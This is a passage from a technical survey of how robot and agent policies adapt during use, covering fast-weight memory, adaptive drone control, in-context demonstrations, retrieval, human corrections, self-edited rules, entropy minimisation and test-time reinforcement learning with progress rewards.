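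Their remedy is a transformer that reads a set of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state, and outputs a vector h that describes the environment. It learns to do this by using h to predict next states. The order of the transitions doesn't matter, because a wall stays in the same place whenever the agent bumps into it. The model then chooses the action with the highest value:

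π(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, [h; z])ᵀ z

Here z encodes the task, and F is the learned forecast of where action a leads. Since F now depends on h, the same task can produce different actions in different environments. During training, a second version also samples task vectors from a region around h, so that conflicting environments occupy separate parts of the vector space.

Bobrin and colleagues tested both versions only in simulation. In random mazes that were not used in training, the second version scored 0.55 and the original model 0.10. On a simulated four-legged walker under new wind directions, the second version scored 640 and the original 250. When the model was given a label for its environment instead of an estimate, it scored 0.92 in the training mazes and 0.08 in new ones, so the labels did not help it in unfamiliar mazes.

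This estimator is slower than the ones for walking and flying. It first needs a record of the agent exploring with random actions, and it performed poorly when that record was shorter than a full episode of 100 steps.

### Adapting a few coefficients to the wind

Engineers can also write the inference rule themselves, as they do in adaptive control. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, combined such a rule with a pretrained network. They approximate the unmodelled force of the air on a drone as

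f ≈ φ(q, q̇) a(w)

where q and q̇ describe the drone's position and motion, and w is the wind. The neural network φ stays frozen in flight. Only a, a list of 12 coefficients that mix the network's outputs, changes with the wind.

The network learned from 12 minutes of flight, two at each of six wind speeds. During training, a second network was trained to predict the wind speed from φ's output, while φ was trained to make that prediction harder. This moves information about the particular wind from the network to the coefficients.

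In flight, a small onboard computer corrects the estimated coefficients â at 50 steps a second:

dâ/dt = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs

The first term slowly pulls the coefficients back to zero. The second reduces the difference between the predicted force φâ and the measured force y. The third responds to s, which combines the drone's errors in position and velocity. The matrix P allows larger corrections to coefficients that are still uncertain, and R allows for noise in the measurement.

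The following table gives the drone's mean distance, in centimetres, from a figure-eight path that it was supposed to follow.

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Conventional controller | Adaptive rule without the trained network | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Varying between 6.1 and 10.9 | 28.2 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

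The training winds reached only 6.1 metres per second, so the last three rows show results in stronger winds than the training covered. Most of the improvement over the conventional controller comes from the adaptive rule, but the trained network makes a large difference when the wind keeps changing. Outdoors, using GPS in a gentle breeze, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres.

O'Connell and colleagues also prove that the drone's error shrinks exponentially to within a bound that grows with the force model's error, the measurement noise and the speed at which the wind changes. RAPTOR offers no comparable guarantee. But Neural-Fly can correct only for forces that its formula can express, and it could not discover a new way of moving, as LocoFormer does when a robot loses part of a leg. Its behavior near the limits of the drone's motors has not yet been studied.

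### Fast weights as memory

A robot arm that assembles a toy for five minutes has to remember which steps it has done, because the workbench can look the same before and after a step, and the current image may not show which step comes next. A short hidden vector may be too small to hold this history, and a transformer that keeps all of it responds more slowly as the history grows. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) instead stores the history in fast weights, which here are the weights W of a small network f_W inside the policy. The rest of the policy stays fixed during use.

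At each step t, learned projections turn the policy's current features into three vectors, a key K, a value V and a query Q. The features include a summary of the camera images, the arm's joint positions and its actions. The system takes one gradient step on the fast weights and then reads from the updated memory:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇‖f_W(K_t) − V_t‖²

O_t = f_{W_t}(Q_t)

The inner update trains the small network to return V_t when given K_t. It needs no labels, since both vectors come from the robot's own data. If W is a single number starting at 0, with K = 1, V = 2 and η = 0.25, the first update moves W to 1, and two more identical observations move it to 1.5 and then 1.75. Repeated frames change the memory less and less, while an unexpected frame changes it more. This suits robots, whose camera streams contain many near-duplicate frames.

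Remembering V is useful only if it helps the robot choose better actions later, so the outer training optimizes for this. Jiang and colleagues run the inner updates along recorded robot sequences, measure the error of the predicted actions at every step, and adjust the projections, the step size and the starting weights W₀ to reduce it. Because W₀ affects the actions through the inner updates, which are themselves gradient steps, they have to calculate gradients through those steps. To limit the computer memory this takes, they divide each sequence into segments and stop the gradients at the boundaries, but carry the fast weights over.

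Outer training can also prepare the memory to use failures. For one task, Jiang and colleagues recorded the robot's mistakes and a human operator's corrections. All the actions updated the fast weights, but only the corrections counted towards the outer loss. This improved the policy's score by 36%. Training on the corrections alone improved the two policies with long memories by 13% on average.

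The memory layers sit inside GR00T N1.7, an existing VLA. A gate controls how much they add to the output of its attention layers:

O = tanh(α) ⊙ O_memory + O_attention

The symbol ⊙ means that each feature has its own gate value. Every α starts at 0.001, so the memory initially contributes about a thousandth of its output and the pretrained model works almost as before. Training can then open the gate where the memory helps. The first training stage also freezes everything except the new layers. This protection applies only to training. The later, task-specific stage adjusts all the parameters, and during use the gate values are fixed and don't screen out bad updates. A bad update disappears when the run ends because every run starts again from W₀, whereas updates to stored parameters persist between runs.

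### What RoboTTT gained from a longer history

Pretraining used the 8,000-step context, which covers more than four minutes at 30 steps a second. The task-specific training that followed used only 1,000 steps. Longer pretraining sequences still helped, raising the average score on three assembly tasks from 43.9% with 1,000 steps to 71.5% with 8,000.

RoboTTT averaged 79% in the main comparison, while the same VLA without history scored 42%. The reported gain of 87% is therefore relative, and the difference is 37 percentage points. For one task, the comparison includes the extra training on corrections. The scores also give credit for partly finished assemblies. RoboTTT completed 24 of 50 trials, and the VLA without history completed 6. On the hardest task, which has ten stages and takes about five minutes, RoboTTT completed 2 of 10 trials and no other policy completed any.

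A longer history doesn't always help. Giving the original VLA one past frame lowered its score on a toy-car task from 57% to 39.5%, perhaps because it learned misleading correlations between past and present. The form of the memory also matters. Jiang and colleagues compared RoboTTT with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent memory that uses a simpler update without gradient descent. Gated DeltaNet averaged 56% in the main comparison. It failed all 10 trials that required copying an assembly from a single human video, while RoboTTT succeeded in 6.

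However, RoboTTT and Gated DeltaNet performed nearly equally when a person removed a part that the robot had already fitted. RoboTTT refitted the part in 33 of 40 trials and Gated DeltaNet in 31, against 21 for the VLA without history. Having some long memory seems to matter much more for noticing a missing part than whether that memory is updated by gradient descent.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RoboTTT doesn't handle every failure that occurs in use, and suggest combining it with reinforcement learning. A follow-up, *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026), trains the fast weights to keep only the information that the robot can't get from its current observation or from a separate store of retrieved memories.

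### Factors that training never varied

Training does not teach a policy to recognise differences that never affected its reward. If all the training floors have the same friction, a network earns no extra reward by using slips to estimate it. The bobbing drones are probably another example. RAPTOR was trained with exact, undelayed velocities and uses changes in velocity to work out how a drone responds to its commands, so it can treat a delay it has never encountered as a property of the drone. Eschmann and colleagues propose adding such delays to the training.

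LocoFormer walked on three legs without training on any three-legged robot, so the limit is less strict than it may sound. Adapting to a new factor probably depends mostly on whether its effects resemble those of a factor that varied in training. A locked knee, for example, is a joint that doesn't respond properly to commands, and LocoFormer had trained with widely varying control gains and joint limits.

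A model can still perform worse when a familiar factor takes new values. Bobrin and colleagues' better model scored 0.88 in the mazes it had trained on and 0.55 in new ones. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the states and actions at the start of a test also occur in the training data, which nobody can check for a courtyard the robot hasn't visited.

### Histories without an informative action

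Even a well-trained policy learns nothing about which environment it is in from observations that fit every candidate equally well, and a memory of 8,000 steps doesn't solve this problem. A delivery robot rolling steadily across level paving can collect thousands of such observations, because wet and dry stone produce much the same sensor readings until the wheels brake or turn sharply.

In adaptive control, the missing condition is called persistent excitation, which means that the motion keeps supplying information about every coefficient. Engineers can add small extra movements to achieve it, but these take the drone off its path. Neural-Fly remains stable without persistent excitation, partly because the term −λâ pulls coefficients towards zero when the data carries no information about them. This keeps them from drifting but doesn't make them correct.

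Some training methods also do little to teach a policy to seek evidence about its conditions. RAPTOR's student copies teachers already fitted to their drones, and a teacher fitted to its drone's thrust has no need to test it. The walking policy in Rapid Motor Adaptation was trained with the true conditions as an input. Both methods work because flying and walking reveal the dynamics at almost every step. But a vehicle would not learn to test its brakes briefly at the edge of the courtyard by copying a teacher that was given the friction, because that teacher would never demonstrate the test.

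LocoFormer's training could in principle reward such a test, because information from one attempt can raise the reward in later ones. Bobrin and colleagues instead rely on random actions, which they expect could fail in more complex environments. Random braking and steering would also be unsafe in traffic, so a vehicle's designers would have to script a safe test or reward the policy for finding one.

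## Adapting from demonstrations, corrections and stored experience

People can also tell a policy about a factor that it would not discover by itself. Hospital staff could film somebody driving the delivery robot across the wet courtyard, or write a note telling it to brake 6 metres before each stop after rain, and engineers could add the video or note to the model's input. This in-context adaptation works only if the model has already learned to use such material. In September 2026, several groups tested whether large general-purpose models can use it when controlling robot arms.

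### From a video to a movement

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, built a system called GPT-Policy around GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. They gave the model no robot-specific training. Three components run in a loop:

- The context compiler selects the frames of a demonstration that show a relevant change. It puts them in order, with times and camera labels, and adds the recorded arm movements if there are any.
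- The vision-language model outputs a request, such as moving the gripper to a given position and orientation.
- The controller plans a path to that position and calculates the joint angles along it. It rejects the request if the calculated pose is off by more than 2 to 3 millimetres or about 1 degree, depending on the robot. Otherwise it moves the arm within set speed limits. In both cases it returns new images and a report of what happened.

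The model's part in step t is

a_t ~ π_θ(· | T, c_t, o_t, f_{t−1})

where T is the instruction, c_t the compiled context, o_t the current images and arm position, and f_{t−1} the controller's last report. A demonstration changes c_t, and the weights θ never change.

Without a demonstration, the robot failed all three attempts to pick up a towel and all three to pick up a notebook. With one video of a person doing the task, it succeeded in two of three attempts at each. The video contained no robot commands, so it could show only the approach, such as where to grip. If the video made no difference, the chance that all four successes would be in the six attempts with a video is about 3%.

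Adding the arm's recorded movements to a robot video improved results further when the task was unscrewing a bottle cap. The robot succeeded in none of three attempts without a demonstration, two of three with the video alone, and all three with the video and recorded movements. The video supplied only 13 frames, and 205 recorded samples showed how the arm had moved between them. For unplugging and reinserting a plug with recorded movements, the paper reports two successes in three attempts in its table but none in its text.

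In another task, the robot had to put a lemon on a pink plate hidden by a towel. It removed the towel only to find the plate. But the two arms collided repeatedly in these trials, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the system needs a separate safety layer that checks both arms' paths together. They leave adaptation to changed friction for future work, so their results concern new tasks more than new dynamics.

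### Selecting the examples

A model can take in only a limited amount of context, so someone has to decide which parts of a demonstration to include. *RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a frozen GPT-6 Astra, and it stores demonstrations and the robot's own recent actions in the same format: an observation, the commands, a receipt showing how many commands the controller executed, and the resulting observation. In one run, the model proposed 15 commands for building a tower, but the controller stopped after five. The receipt recorded this, and the model's next plan used smaller rotations.

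RoboICL can send at most 50 images per request. Each stored piece needs an image from before and one from after, so K demonstrations of J pieces each and B pieces from the current run need up to

2KJ + 2B

images. One demonstration with J = B = 12 needs 48. On four simulated tasks, this even split scored 80.25 out of 100 for progress. Giving the demonstration 22 pieces and the current run only 2 lowered the score to 60.75. It also helps to spread the pieces from the current run over its whole length, because keeping only the first piece and the latest 11 scored 73.50. Liu and colleagues chose their settings on these same tasks, so the advantage may be smaller on others.

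*ICI-VLA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the examples given to a VLA as the task proceeds. The examples come from a library of about 11,200 recordings, cut into roughly 140,000 pieces of 25 actions each. During use, an encoder network compares the current situation with the library and retrieves three pieces for the VLA to use as context.

Similar images can call for opposite movements, such as opening and closing the same drawer. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the encoder with dynamic time warping, which measures how far apart two movements are while allowing one to run faster than the other:

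DTW = min over W of Σ δ(p_u, p_v)

Here W pairs points p_u on one movement with points p_v on the other, and δ is the distance between them. The correct movement is unknown during use, so the encoder must learn to predict a good match from the images, the instruction and the arm's position. After training, it ranked the best match first for 70.8% of test queries, up from 27.8%. The weights of the encoder and the VLA change only during this training, before use.

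| Test | Measure | No demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboICL, ten simulated tasks | Progress (0–100) | 45.6 | 60.6 (one each for nine tasks) |
| RoboICL, three tasks on a real arm | Progress (0–100) | 14.5 | 63.3 (one), 78.9 (three) |
| ICI-VLA, LIBERO simulator | Success | 94.5% | 97.7% (three) |
| ICI-VLA, RoboTwin 2.0 simulator | Success | 34.6% | 60.4% (three) |
| ICI-VLA, four tasks on real arms | Success | 63.0% | 83.2% (three) |

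ICI-VLA's figures without demonstrations come from VLA-0, a similar model that does not use examples, so the differences also reflect how the two models were trained. ICI-VLA's simulated tests also share some kinds of task and object with its training data. RoboICL is closer to the situation of a robot with a new task, because it needs only a recording of that task.

Part of RoboICL's performance comes from something other than demonstrations. With GPT-6 Astra, it scored 54.8 on eight open-ended tasks with no demonstrations available. The same model scored 34.4 with the controller from *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), which stores the run's history and gives commands differently.

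### Examples that mislead

Demonstrations can also make a robot perform worse. While training the VLA, Yang and colleagues blank out some of the action numbers it has to produce, which makes it harder for the model to continue a sequence without looking at the scene. When they left this step out but retrieved the same examples, success fell to 71.5% on LIBERO and 10.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, well below the rates for VLA-0 without examples. They suspect that the model then copies the examples too readily, but acknowledge that the comparison does not prove this. Retrieving more than three examples also reduced success.

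The relevance of stored examples matters more than their number. In *SAIL* (Sato, Iwasawa and colleagues, 2026), a frozen vision-language model proposes a complete arm movement, tries it in a simulator and revises it using a score for each step. The system adds successful movements to an archive and retrieves the one whose starting image is most similar to the current one. With up to 15 trials in the simulator, this method succeeded on 65% of test cases. The success rate was 50% with a random example from the archive, 45% with one fixed example and 49% with three fixed examples. However, image similarity would not distinguish wet paving from polished stone, so a delivery robot would also need to store a measurement such as wheel slip and use it in the search.

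*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that in-context learning matched or exceeded the best published results in most of 12 settings, but that the benefit depended on how well the examples covered the test tasks. In RoboICL, one demonstration raised the tower-building score from 16 to 100 but lowered the object-sorting score from 100 to 71. Given three demonstrations of towel folding, a real robot arm scored 100 on the same towel and 40 on a larger one. Liu and colleagues think the arm followed the demonstrated movement too closely.

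A demonstration from a different body causes a similar problem. If a light delivery robot copies how a heavy van brakes, it may get the order of actions right but every distance wrong. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) uses one set of examples to show how each command moves the robot and another to show how to combine commands into a task. When the body changes, an engineer could keep the task examples and re-record only the effects of the commands.

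Demonstrations cannot supply information that a robot's sensors don't capture. In RoboICL's peg-insertion trials, a real arm stalled in three of five attempts even with three demonstrations. Its camera images changed little once the peg touched the edge of the hole, so they did not show which way to move.

### Learning how an environment responds

A model may also need to know how its surroundings react, and a demonstration of a task shows this only partly. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with software agents on unfamiliar websites. An agent trying to book a flight can fail because it tries to click "Search" on a site whose button is labelled "Go", or because it does not know that "Go" opens a calendar.

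For the wrong label, they add a vector δ to the last internal features H of the language model. A fixed matrix W turns these features into a score for every possible next word:

scores = (H + δ)Wᵀ = HWᵀ + δWᵀ

Before each prediction, one gradient step adjusts δ so that the model better predicts the text already on the page, which serves as its own label. As the second form of the equation shows, the vector raises or lowers each word's score by the same amount wherever the word might appear. Suppose "Search" scores 2 and "Go" scores 1, which gives "Search" a probability of 0.73. If δ takes 0.5 from "Search" and adds 1.5 to "Go", the two probabilities swap. The vector can therefore adapt the agent to a site's vocabulary, but it cannot represent the fact that a click opens a calendar. The model's weights stay fixed, and δ returns to zero at the start of each episode.

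The agent learns how the site behaves by exploring it before any user assigns a task. A language model invents ten characters with different aims, such as a first-time user who searches without choosing a date. The agent acts out each one, and after every action a model writes a short rule about what changed. The agent sees the rules so far and tries something new. Another model then removes trivial and repeated rules, and the rest become part of the context for all later tasks, with no change to any weights.

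With these rules in its context, an agent built on GPT-4.1 solved about 11 of the 48 tasks that span several sites, up from 1 (the gain from 2% to 23% mentioned earlier).

In epistemic POMDP terms, the site's behaviour is the hidden environment M, and an exploratory click is an action taken to gain information. One click on "Go" nearly settles whether a calendar will appear, because a website usually responds the same way each time. A single wheel slip is weaker evidence, because a wet leaf could have caused it.

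### The price of exploration

A physical robot uses time and battery charge on every test and cannot undo a collision, whereas a wrong click on a test copy of a website does almost no harm. Cheng and colleagues' mobile robot took 25.5 minutes on average to search for a single object. Ten such runs would take more than four hours, and conditions might change in that time, for example if a wet courtyard dried.

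A short test can still be worthwhile. Suppose the paving is wet with a probability of 0.3, and a robot that brakes normally on wet paving loses 20 seconds correcting its position. The expected loss is 6 seconds. Always braking early costs 2 seconds per stop. A brake test costs 1 second, after which the robot brakes early only if it needs to:

1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 seconds

For one stop, testing saves only 0.4 seconds over always braking early. If the result remains valid for ten stops, the expected time lost is 7 seconds with the test and 20 without it. This assumes that the test is harmless and conclusive. On ice near pedestrians, the robot should brake early without testing.

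### Trying again after a failure

If a failed attempt does no harm, a robot can use it to learn about its environment with no extra work. *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) uses failed attempts to update the weights of a robot arm's policy. After a failure, the arm returns to its starting position, but the objects stay where the failure left them. A second network, trained beforehand, estimates how promising each moment of the attempt was. The actions during which this estimate fell most become negative examples. The policy then proposes moderately different actions for the same moments, and those with the highest estimated value become positive examples. Ten gradient steps train the policy to favour the positive examples over the negative ones, and small random changes to the arm's movements add variety to the next attempt.

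With updates and up to five attempts per task, the average success rate on one group of six simulated tasks rose from 47.0% to 63.4%. Retrying without updates reached 59.1%, so about three quarters of the gain came from having more attempts. On a second group of tests, the success rate was 52.2% for the original policy, 64.9% with plain retries and 70.9% with updates. On a real arm, the average gain over the original policy was 11.7 percentage points.

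The method needs someone or something to report whether each attempt succeeded, and the task must allow another attempt. A robot arm that misses a cup can reach for it again, but a drone that misjudges a gust near a wall may crash before it can try again.

### Corrections from people

A person can show an agent what the result should have been, which a failed attempt alone does not. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, 30 people each completed 20 writing or visual-design tasks with a software agent. Besides sending messages, they could edit the agent's plan or work directly, which helps when a correction is easier to make than to describe.

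One version of the agent turns the corrections into notes about the user's preferences and reusable procedures, without changing the weights. Another trains LoRA matrices to make the corrected result more likely than the agent's first draft. The researchers measured progress by scoring the agent's first draft on each new task, before the person helped. Success improved by 4.5% to 12.9% with notes and by 4.5% to 20.9% with weight updates. Only five people tested each version in each field, so these ranges do not show that training works better than notes.

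Users can read and correct the notes. They can't read a trained matrix, but it captures habits that are hard to put into words. For the delivery robot, a note would suit a ward's preferred door, and training might suit the way an experienced driver steers around people. These experiments do not show that the gains carry over to physical movement.

### Rules that outlast the run

*RoboFoundry* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lets a frozen model rewrite the files that surround it, including its rules, memory procedures and skills. After a failed run, the system classifies the cause, for example as faulty perception or planning, and proposes an edit. It then reruns the task and keeps the edit only if it fixes the failure.

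An edit becomes a general rule only after a further test. The system takes stored failures of the same kind from other tasks, uses the new rule to propose repairs, and compares them with the repairs that worked. It adopts the rule if the proposed repairs score at least as well on average. However, the test involves no new runs, and the same frozen model does the scoring, so an error in the model's understanding could affect both the rule and its evaluation.

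In a simulated household, the agent's original instructions allowed plans of up to 20 actions. Under the revised rules, the agent is encouraged to take one action at a time and must make a new observation after each movement. It must also move closer after failing to reach an object, whereas it previously kept repeating the failed grasp.

On EmbodiedBench, a set of 1,128 simulated tasks, these changes raised GPT-5.5's average success rate from 56.9% to 72.7%. Without general rules, GPT-5.5 reached 65.5%. The stronger GPT-6 Astra gained less, from 71.9% to 78.0%. On a real robot, RoboFoundry combined GPT-5.5 with an existing VLA and succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts to assemble nesting dolls, compared with 3 for the VLA alone.

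The methods differ in what remains after a run, and so in how long a mistake can last:

| Method | Do weights change in use? | What remains after the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Policy, RoboICL | No | Nothing, unless an engineer saves the record |
| ICI-VLA | No | The existing library |
| SAIL | No | Successful movements in the archive |
| Vector of Chen and colleagues | Only the added vector | Nothing |
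| Exploration by Chen and colleagues | No | Written rules about the environment |
| FAR | Yes | Successful recoveries for later training |
| Human corrections as notes | No | Preferences and procedures |
| Human corrections as training | Yes, the LoRA matrices | The trained matrices |
| RoboFoundry | No | Edited rules, memory procedures and skills |

A wrong note can do as much lasting damage as a bad weight update. Chen and colleagues' filter removes trivial and repeated rules but does not test whether the others are true. Even a tested rule can fail later. One of RoboFoundry's rules prioritizes the environment's feedback over the camera image when judging whether an object is within reach. This rule helped in the simulator but would mislead a robot with a faulty proximity sensor.

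Notes are at least easy to inspect. An engineer can store each one with its date and the conditions in which it held, and have the robot check it again when those conditions change. A note such as "braking at 4 metres is enough" would then apply only to dry paving, and the robot would not rely on it after rain.

### Waiting for the model

Large models are also slow. With one demonstration, RoboICL needed about 40 requests to build a tower. These took 31.5 minutes of model time, or about 47 seconds each. A delivery robot moving at 1.4 metres a second would travel about 66 metres in that time.

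A robot can make fewer requests by carrying out more of each plan before asking again. Liu and colleagues tried this with a small model that decides whether to continue the current plan. On a pick-up task, requests fell from 116 to 60 and successes rose from four out of five to five out of five. On a block-alignment task, requests fell from 181 to 121, but successes dropped from three out of five to two out of five.

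Sato and colleagues instead trained a small policy on 120 successful movements from their search. This cut the average time per real trial from 645 to 72 seconds, and both versions succeeded in five of six trials. Because this training happens before use, the policy does not benefit from a new demonstration without retraining.

Another option is to have a slow model plan and a fast policy control movement. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* cites Figure's Helix, in which a vision-language model guides a policy that runs 200 times a second. In a vehicle built this way, a note about rain could make the slow model set a lower speed before the courtyard, but the fast policy would have to handle any slip itself.

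## Choosing a learning signal when there are no labels

If that fast policy handles slips badly, and neither its history nor its context helps, engineers can train it during use with a proxy objective or a reward. The quickest signals come from the model's own outputs, so they tend to contain the same mistakes. Signals from the surroundings or from a person can contradict those outputs, but they arrive only after the robot has acted.

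### A second task that supplies its own labels

In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave an image classifier a second task whose labels can be generated automatically. A program rotates each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. The two tasks share the network's early layers but have separate final layers, and training minimises both losses together. During use, there are no class labels, so the system can compute only the rotation loss. It takes gradient steps on that loss to adjust the shared layers before it classifies the picture.

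One version took ten steps for each picture and then discarded the change. An online version took one step per picture and kept it.

The method relies on features that reveal a noisy picture's orientation also helping to identify the object. If l_m is the loss on the object task, a small step of size η changes it by about

Δl_m ≈ −η ∇l_m · ∇l_s

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and the object loss then falls. Sun and colleagues proved this for smooth convex losses and a small enough step. The researchers also measured the relationship on 75 sets of corrupted pictures, because neural networks don't have convex losses. The correlation between the dot product and the improvement in test error was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one.

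A deployed system can't check this condition, because computing ∇l_m requires the correct label, but some failures are easy to understand afterwards. On a set of video frames, updating the model raised accuracy from 15.5% to 21.6% for dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% for ships, but left it at 70.2% for airplanes. Most of the airplane images that Sun and colleagues inspected had black margins that showed how the image had been rotated, and an airplane in an empty sky has no obvious upright position.

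Pictures of a courtyard do have one, so this signal might help the delivery robot at dusk, but the robot would learn nothing about grip from it. Sun and colleagues also shuffled their test pictures before the online updates, which a moving robot can't do with its camera stream.

### Making predictions more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapted existing classifiers by minimising the entropy of their predictions,

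H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to answer c. The system needs only its inputs and its own predictions, so the signal is available at once.

Suppose a model gives "dry" a probability of 0.60 and "wet" 0.40. The log-odds of "dry" are z = ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.405, and the gradient of the entropy with respect to z is

dH/dz = −z p (1 − p) = −0.405 × 0.60 × 0.40 = −0.097

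A gradient step of size 1 subtracts this number, which raises z to 0.503 and the probability of "dry" to 0.62. This improves the prediction if the paving is dry. If it is wet, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.40 to 0.38, and the loss computed from a label, −ln p, would rise from 0.92 to 0.98. Entropy falls by the same amount in both cases because its calculation does not use the true answer. Further steps move the probability of "dry" towards 1.

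Minimising the entropy of a single prediction can only strengthen the answer the model already prefers. Tent avoids this by adjusting parameters shared across a batch of 64 or 128 images. If fog affects the whole batch and most of the model's preferred answers are right, a shared correction can increase the model's confidence in the right answers and change some of the wrong ones.

Tent also re-estimates the average and spread of the network's features on the new data. On one set of severely corrupted images, this step produced most of the improvement. It cut the error from 67.2% to 42.6% on its own, and adding the entropy updates cut it to 37.3%.

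A classifier trained on handwritten digits misclassified 71.3% of photographed house numbers. Tent raised the error to 79.8%, probably because most of the predictions it reinforced were wrong. Across 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, entropy and task loss usually both fell, but their changes had a rank correlation of only 0.22, so the size of the entropy reduction was a poor predictor of how much task performance improved.

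### Comparing a predicted image with the real one

Some VLAs first predict the image that the camera should record a few steps later, then use this prediction to choose their actions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models*, turn the prediction into a learning signal. Their method, T³VF, waits for the real image and computes

L = (1/B) Σ L_img(ô_{t+n}, o_{t+n})

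Here ô is the predicted image, o the image that arrives n steps later, and B the number of such pairs in an update. L_img is the image loss from the original training. The update changes only a few learned input vectors. Ji and colleagues use a related signal in VANE, which predicts future visual features. A vehicle could similarly compare its predicted motion with the motion its sensors measure.

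Unlike entropy, this signal can show that a confident prediction was wrong. If the delivery robot predicts that it will stop at a door but the camera shows that it slid past, the loss is high regardless of the model's confidence.

However, a mismatch can have two causes. The image prediction may have been poor, or the prediction may have been sound and the action wrong. To separate them, T³VF samples K actions for the same observation and calculates their variance around the average action ā:

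σ² = (1/K) Σ ‖â_k − ā‖²

When the sampled actions are nearly the same, the method treats the error as coming from the image prediction and uses the pair for training. It accepts a pair only if the variance of the actions is low compared with recent steps, because a fixed threshold would accept almost every pair in easy stretches and almost none in hard ones.

Park and colleagues tested T³VF in simulation under seven kinds of change, including new camera positions, lighting and starting poses. Average success rose from 49.3% to 52.1% with a VLA already trained on such changes, but only from 39.8% to 40.3% with one that was not. With the second VLA, success fell slightly under three of the seven kinds of change.

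The choice of filter mattered as much as the choice of signal. Under changed starting poses, the first VLA succeeded in 29.0% of runs without updates and 29.8% when it learned from every pair. A fixed variance threshold lowered the success rate to 28.6%, while the relative threshold raised it to 31.8%. With the relative threshold, episodes took about 1.3 times as long as without adaptation, compared with 1.7 times when the model learned from every pair.

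Sampled actions can agree and still be wrong. A robot that always starts braking 4 metres before the door would pass an agreement filter, slide on the wet paving, and learn to predict the slide. Whether it then brakes earlier depends on how its original training connected predicted images to actions.

### Rewarding progress towards the goal

A reward can judge an action more directly. In *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which calls its method TT-VLA, a separate pretrained model looks at the camera images and the instruction and estimates how much of the task is complete, as a number p_t between 0 and 1. The reward is the change in this estimate:

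r_t = p_t − p_{t−1}

A reward for progress toward the goal is available after every action and can be given without knowing whether the task succeeded. For example, if a robot is putting a banana on a plate, moving the banana closer to the plate should earn a positive reward, and moving it away should earn a negative one.

The update makes rewarded actions more likely, within limits. Let ρ_t be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. Training maximises

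L = min(ρ_t r_t, clip(ρ_t, 0.8, 1.2) r_t)

where "clip" replaces values outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. If an action raises progress from 0.40 to 0.45, making it 10% likelier raises L from 0.050 to 0.055. Beyond 20%, L stays at 0.060, so this reward gives no reason to push the policy further. For an action that loses progress, the incentive stops once the action is 20% less likely.

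The main experiments updated LoRA matrices after every eight actions and restored the original policy before each new episode. A mistaken update could therefore affect only the rest of one episode.

### Why the method omits a value function

The usual form of this algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, also trains a value function V, which estimates the reward still to come. It can then judge an action by

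δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where γ determines how much later rewards count. TT-VLA leaves V out, partly because one episode provides too little data to learn it. The paper also proves that a value function equal to the remaining progress would cancel the signal. In the example above, the remaining progress falls from 0.60 to 0.55, so with γ = 1

δ = 0.05 + 0.55 − 0.60 = 0

The same happens for every other action, good or bad. With γ = 0.99, the result is −0.0055, which would discourage an action that helped.

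This proof applies only to a value function that assumes the robot will finish the task from any state. A better value function would give a lower value when a poor grasp made success less likely, so δ would carry useful information. The lack of data is therefore the stronger reason for leaving V out.

TT-VLA has no value function, so it rewards only immediate progress. This can penalise an arm for letting go of an object to get a better grip, or a delivery robot for braking early and covering less ground. On an unfamiliar table, however, a version that included later rewards succeeded in 55.0% of runs, compared with 57.1% for the version that used only immediate rewards.

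### How much the progress reward helped

In the simulated tests, an arm had to put an object on a plate or another receptacle under 15 unfamiliar conditions. Three changed the execution (for example, by moving the object during the run), five changed the appearance of the scene, and seven changed the objects, receptacles or instructions. The table gives the average success rates of four VLAs, in percent, before and after adaptation. OpenVLA-RL is a version of OpenVLA already trained with reinforcement learning.

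| Base model | Execution | Vision | Semantics | Average gain over all 15, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 14.0 → 16.1 | 29.9 → 33.8 | 23.6 → 25.5 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA | 36.4 → 39.9 | 39.8 → 41.9 | 38.6 → 41.5 | 2.7 |
| OpenVLA-RL | 81.5 → 84.2 | 78.3 → 80.0 | 74.9 → 76.4 | 1.8 |
| TraceVLA | 26.9 → 29.0 | 59.5 → 60.3 | 45.1 → 46.8 | 1.5 |

The gains are small but consistent. The success rate rose in 56 of the 60 combinations of model and condition and fell in none. The largest gain was OpenVLA's, from 20.4% to 29.6%, when it had to choose between two receptacles. When the object moved during the run, the four models gained 3.3, 6.7, 5.0 and 0.4 percentage points, in the order of the table. The method also improved OpenVLA on a real arm, in nine tasks with ten trials each.

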